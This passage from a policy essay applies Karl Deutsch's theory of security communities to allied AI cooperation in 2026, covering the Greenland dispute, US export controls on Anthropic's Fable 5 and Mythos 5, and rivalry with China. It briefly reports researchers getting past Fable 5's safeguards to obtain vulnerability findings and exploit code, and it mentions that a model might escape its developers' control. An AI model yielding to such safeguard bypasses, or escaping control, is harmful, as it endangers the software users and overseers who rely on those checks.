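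This arrangement could make the members more predictable to each other. Participants in a joint project have to know when a large training run will begin, how long it will last and what data it will use. Belfield thinks it would also reassure rivals, because an American president could not easily persuade several allies and companies to join a surprise attack in secret.

The allies' influence would depend on their right to object and their freedom to leave, but leaving would probably become a weaker threat as the project succeeded. In Belfield's later phases, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so a member that left might have no alternative. The Netherlands could still threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips, but a member without such control over the supply chain would have little to bargain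 with.

Allies have disappointed each other over technology before. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but Washington excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war. Britain built its own by 1952. Its leaders resented the exclusion and wanted a deterrent against the Soviet Union, but they were not preparing for an American attack. An ally can therefore distrust another's promises about technology and still dependably expect peace between them.

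### How far Deutsch's conditions are met

Zelikow and colleagues' coalition is an alliance, because it exists to meet danger from outside. A security community also requires that the partners do not fear each other. Most of the governments involved in AI cooperation had stopped fearing each other long before 2023, so the institutes can hardly have caused this. It is uncertain whether they would remain unafraid if one of them had far more powerful AI than the rest.

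The allies' public quarrel over values has been about safety. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts this among several signs that led Europeans to perceive an American retreat. Other allies retreated too. Kraus (2025) observes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" never appears in the statement on AI that all the G7 leaders issued that June. But Deutsch's condition concerned only major political values, and a dispute about how strictly to test AI models is closer to a difference over the welfare state, which he allowed. The dispute would become more serious if the allies stopped agreeing on who may control such systems and under what law.

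There is better evidence of trouble with responsiveness. Calcara (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, argues that Washington's priorities leave limited room to accommodate European interests, which hinders cooperation. CERRE's edition of the same study (2026) describes European AI policy as shaped by promises to buy American chips and invest in the United States to avoid higher tariffs and export controls. Buying a partner's technology can be a sign of trust, as Adler and Barnett say of arms purchases, but these promises were made in large part out of fear of penalties.

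Calcara also lists the unpredictability of US policy as a barrier, which is evidence that Deutsch's possible third condition is not met. The United States has explained its participation in the network in terms of national advantage. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives promoting innovation and American values and resisting authoritarian influence as aims, and says that CAISI will advocate for US interests. A government with such aims can still be a reliable partner, provided that other members can predict when its interests will lead it to withdraw.

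Some European governments are rehearsing for an AI emergency. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe simulated AI crises they ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a program developed with the British institute. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members. Each country's exercises were separate, so they gave governments more practice at handling a crisis than at responding to each other's requests during one.

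| Indicator | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible major values | Most network members are democracies | Disputes over the importance of AI safety, though these may not touch major values |
| Mutual responsiveness | Kenya's fraud tasks entered the third joint test | Little American flexibility toward European interests, according to Calcara |
| Mutual predictability | Shared testing methods and published guidance | Unpredictable US policy; US absence from the third test |
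| Nascent phase | Regular meetings; a strong state that launched the network | No outside body that verifies what governments promise each other |
| Ascendant phase | British and American testing of unreleased models | No general sharing of such models or their results across the network |
| Mature phase | Many members already expect peace with one another | That peace is older than AI cooperation, which has no common authority |

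The network fits the nascent phase best, but so would many technical bodies that never develop further. The Universal Postal Union sets common rules for mail, and its members include countries that have fought each other. The number of agreements is also a weak sign of progress toward the ascendant phase. *Multiplex Communities and the Emergence of International Conflict* (2018) grouped states by their cooperation agreements and found that those belonging to only one group were no less likely than others to come into conflict with fellow members. A better sign would be a government letting partners test an unreleased model when it had something to lose by doing so. Britain and the United States have done this together, but the other eight members have no comparable record as a group.

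### Why laboratories are a different case

The leading AI companies also cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Zelikow and colleagues describe it as a private body whose members share best practices and must commit to safety to join. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made a joint appeal at a working lunch with G7 leaders in France, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Such an appeal requires little of the companies, so it is poor evidence that they trust one another.

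Companies fall outside Deutsch's definition because they are not sovereign and do not wage war on one another. If Anthropic and OpenAI have a dispute, they can take it to an American court and expect the police to enforce the judgment. In Deutsch's terms, they operate inside an amalgamated security community, the United States, whose common government keeps the peace between them. A laboratory fears that a rival will take its customers, researchers or technical lead, or will release something dangerous in its hurry to win. A pluralistic security community would not remove such fears even among states, since its members may still compete hard.

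The term "community of practice" describes part of this cooperation better. Adler borrowed it from Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's research on how people learn a job. Security researchers at competing companies have long followed similar customs when they find a flaw, such as warning those affected and limiting who sees the details. The term fits the researchers better than it fits the companies, whose executives may be racing each other while their security staff exchange warnings.

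The testers at the government institutes are closer to what Adler had in mind, because their habits can affect how states treat each other. A tester in Nairobi who has worked through the same tasks as colleagues in Singapore may more readily believe their next warning. But these testers do not decide whether a government will share a model.

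## What 2026 showed about trust among allies, and where the comparison fails

In 2026 the United States had two serious quarrels with its allies. It refused to rule out taking Greenland, a NATO member's territory, by force, and it cut allies off from two of the most capable AI models. The Greenland quarrel directly concerns Deutsch's definition of a security community, which is about war, while the AI quarrel has more to do with his conditions for one, especially responsiveness.

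### Greenland

Greenland governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark. President Donald Trump first tried to buy it in 2019, and later called American ownership an "absolute necessity" for national security. In early January 2026 his press secretary said that using the military was "always an option". The threat baffled Danish officials, according to Fortune (2026), because a 1951 agreement already allowed the United States to build and run military facilities there. Danish officials met Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio at the White House on January 14. The two sides set up a working group, but the Danish side still saw a "fundamental disagreement" (Fortune, 2026).

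Several European countries sent small military teams to Greenland that month. The initial aim was to explore how Europeans might support Denmark, for example with maritime surveillance, according to *America's Fixation on Greenland* (2026) from SWP, a German research institute. Trump vowed to put tariffs on eight European countries from February 1 unless Denmark gave up the island. After talks in Davos with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he withdrew the tariff threat and backed off his threat to seize Greenland. He announced a "framework" for a deal but gave no details, as AFP's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026) noted on January 22.

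The three governments signed an agreement on September 22. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) sets out its terms. The United States may open new military facilities at two sites and expand its existing space base. It also gains a say over sensitive foreign investments, and countries outside NATO may not build military facilities without the consent of all three governments. If Greenland becomes independent, it must commit to staying in NATO. The agreement has no expiry date, but it does not transfer sovereignty. Greenland's parliament approved it on November 3 (ABC News, *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US*, 2026). In Denmark's parliament, all 109 members present voted in favor on November 19 (AFP, *Denmark's parliament ratifies security agreement with US, Greenland*).

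One reading is that the dispute refutes the claim that the North Atlantic is a security community. Deutsch's definition concerns what people dependably expect, and Denmark's intelligence services had named the United States as a potential threat to the kingdom for the first time. SWP wanted Denmark and Greenland to work out which European forces they needed to counter "any military action by the US", as well as the threat Trump saw from China and Russia. When an American general treated Canada as a possible enemy in 1935, the president rebuked the officers involved, but in 2026 the threat came from the White House. NATO's founding treaty commits members not to threaten force against each other, so the January statements already breached its norms. They also made peace with Denmark something a government might weigh against alternatives, and Adler and Barnett say members of a mature community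 do not treat peace that way.

The other reading starts from how the dispute ended. The United States did not use force, the three governments negotiated, and two elected parliaments approved the result. SWP reports that more than 73 percent of Americans rejected using force to take Greenland, that several senior Republicans spoke out against it, and that a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to prohibit spending public money on annexing an ally's territory by force. Deutsch was interested in the expectations of peoples as well as governments, and most Americans apparently still regarded an attack on Denmark as out of the question.

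The absence of fighting is by itself weak evidence of a security community, as the Cold War showed. The community restrained Washington if attacking an ally was politically impossible, but not if threats had gained enough to make an attack unnecessary. Tabatabai and Drennan (2026) write in *The Greenland Test* that Trump got much of what he wanted, short of sovereignty. The 1951 agreement already allowed some of that, but the say over investments and the condition on independence went further. Other governments could conclude that threatening an ally works.

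Denmark and the United States probably failed Deutsch's test in January 2026. The unanimous vote in Copenhagen is weak evidence that they now pass it, because governments also sign agreements out of fear. Danish intelligence's threat assessments over the next few years should be better evidence. But the dispute gave Denmark no reason to fear Germany or Norway, so most of the relationships Deutsch studied survived it.

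### The June export controls and the "kill switch"

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to immediately cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

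Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* mentions another reported reason, that unauthorized parties had gained access to restricted models. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later said the purpose was to keep infrastructure safe.

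These were reasons to worry about hackers, but the order applied to allies too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet three days after the launch the British were locked out along with everyone else. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials who said that any relief would more likely apply globally. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because it would defeat the purpose of the controls, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026).

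At the G7 summit in France a few days later, diplomats discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* quotes the White House as saying only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would keep addressing its security concerns. A source said the partners could be countries or companies. A list of trusted countries would at least have made access depend partly on how countries had treated each other in the past.

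American organizations began to regain access to Mythos 5 on June 26, while foreign ones were still waiting at the end of the month. Washington lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique described in the Amazon report and promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands. Neither explanation includes the allies' requests as a reason.

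The uncertainty continued after the controls ended. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the official aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. By October 11 the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

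Many Europeans concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology they depended on. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers this overblown, arguing that the June order was a hurried response to one alleged weakness and that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could find less self-destructive ways than shutting off its own most profitable companies. That seems right about the motive, but an ally that loses access to a model that protects its banks or hospitals suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Gillies (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, reported that Carney said "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that Canada should still diversify.

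In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. According to Reiners, the EU official who went to Washington to sign asked above all for guaranteed future access to American chips and models, but came home without even an informal promise. By October the EU and Canada were looking for ways to bargain together and for alternatives to American AI. Governments behave this way when they find a partner unpredictable, not when they expect an invasion.

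### Where the comparison fails

Peaceful change excludes war but allows tariffs, export controls and withheld models, so the June order was compatible with Deutsch's definition. That makes the definition not very helpful to an ally worried about AI. The best reply is that Deutsch also made mutual responsiveness a condition, so a government that repeatedly cuts off its allies without warning is damaging something the peace depends on. It is unclear how quickly that damage matters, because the United States and Mexico have kept their peace for decades with low trust and fairly little responsiveness.

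Frontier AI is also concentrated in one country, the United States. Trump said "we are leading everybody by a lot" in an interview quoted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Deutsch's team would not have considered this fatal to a security community as long as the strong core was responsive to its neighbors, but the American record of responsiveness on AI in 2026 was poor. The allies have some leverage. Before it joined Pax Silica, the EU obtained informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, for example on the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. The allies can also turn to Chinese models that anyone may download, which Reiners describes as comparable in performance and much cheaper to run. Europe would then depend less on Washington, but it would rely on models from a country the EU calls a systemic rival.

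A decisive lead in AI might frighten a country's allies in a way that France's nuclear weapons did not. French warheads could not disarm the United States, and nobody could have used them in secret. A model that finds hidden flaws in software might let its owner enter an ally's military networks unnoticed. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. However, Canada came to trust the United States, which could easily overwhelm it. Canadians' beliefs about American intentions mattered more than the difference in power.

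That reply depends on restraints inside the stronger country, which AI could also weaken. The second reading of the Greenland dispute relied on voters and senators who opposed an attack. Their opposition matters partly because a president needs money from Congress and soldiers who will obey. If AI systems could do much of an army's work, a leader would need fewer people to agree. An ally would then have to trust whoever controlled the systems rather than a whole society.

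AI can also cause disasters that no government intends. Even in a country with no hostile neighbors, a model might help a terrorist or escape its developers' control. Trust among governments would not prevent this, just as good relations with a neighbor do not keep its reactors from melting down. Trust could still reduce the harm by making governments quicker to admit trouble and to believe each other's warnings. In 1986 Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident from its own radiation detectors because the Soviet government had not told it, as a friendly government probably would have. But a warning helps only if there is time to act on it, and prevention would require safety rules that the theory of security communities does not supply.

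Such rules may need inspectors, since outsiders cannot easily see what a company is training. Adler and Barnett expect monitoring to fade as trust grows, so under their theory permanent inspection of AI would suggest that the allies still distrust each other. But inspectors can also look for mistakes and theft. The European nuclear agency Euratom still checks civil nuclear material in France and Germany, which stopped fearing each other long ago. Heavy inspection therefore does not seem to be evidence of distrust in every field, contrary to the theory. It becomes a bad sign when governments start using it to prepare for betrayal by each other.

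Finally, AI models change much faster than security communities form. Americans and Canadians needed roughly half a century to turn an undefended border into a shared source of pride. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in about three months, and Washington changed its rules on who could use such models several times in the same summer. The allies have a head start because most of them stopped expecting war with each other decades ago and only have to keep it that way. They could also agree on procedures that do not depend on any particular model, such as giving notice before cutting off access. But the January crisis suggests that speed is still a problem, because a few weeks of threats were enough to make Europeans think about defending Greenland against the United States, an ally of Denmark since 1949.

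### China and other rivals

Even a perfect community among the allies would leave out China. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that China's leading models were roughly three to eight months behind the American ones in June 2026. The United States and China do not dependably expect peace with each other, and trust between Washington and London, however strong, would not change that. Similarly, Western Europe and North America became a zone of peace during the Cold War while their nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union continued.

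An allied community could make the rivalry with China worse. In Adler and Barnett's model, one sign of a mature community is that its members agree on who is a threat. Beijing may see that solidarity as a bloc preparing to dominate. At the G7 lunch in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*), and Pax Silica aims to counter China in the supply of chips and minerals. Belfield's multinational partnership would reassure rivals only if they could see the allies restraining Washington, and the events of June gave little sign of that.

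Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) disputes the argument that the United States must be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it would bring a decisive military advantage. If it would, they reply, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. They add that the race would raise the risk of losing control of the system, and that victory would concentrate enough power to endanger democracy at home. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other was holding back too. On their argument, an allied project that widened the American lead would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

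Rivals can have that kind of confidence without being friends. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses possible joint research by whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as suitable for cooperation. Both could help the United States and China check compliance with a limit on AI development while they remain suspicious of each other. Deutsch's theory adds little at this stage beyond the reminder that the security communities Adler and Barnett described also began with coordination and outside inspection.

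Deterrence offers a different kind of peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a world in which states don't try to dominate AI because rivals would sabotage the attempt. If that worked, it would prevent a disaster, but the states would still fear each other. They would belong in the same cell of Deutsch's table as the United States and the Soviet Union in 1957. Allies that trust each other may have to live under such an arrangement with China for a long time. They would then need to agree on which projects count as threatening, because a rival's sabotage could hit a data center in any of their countries.
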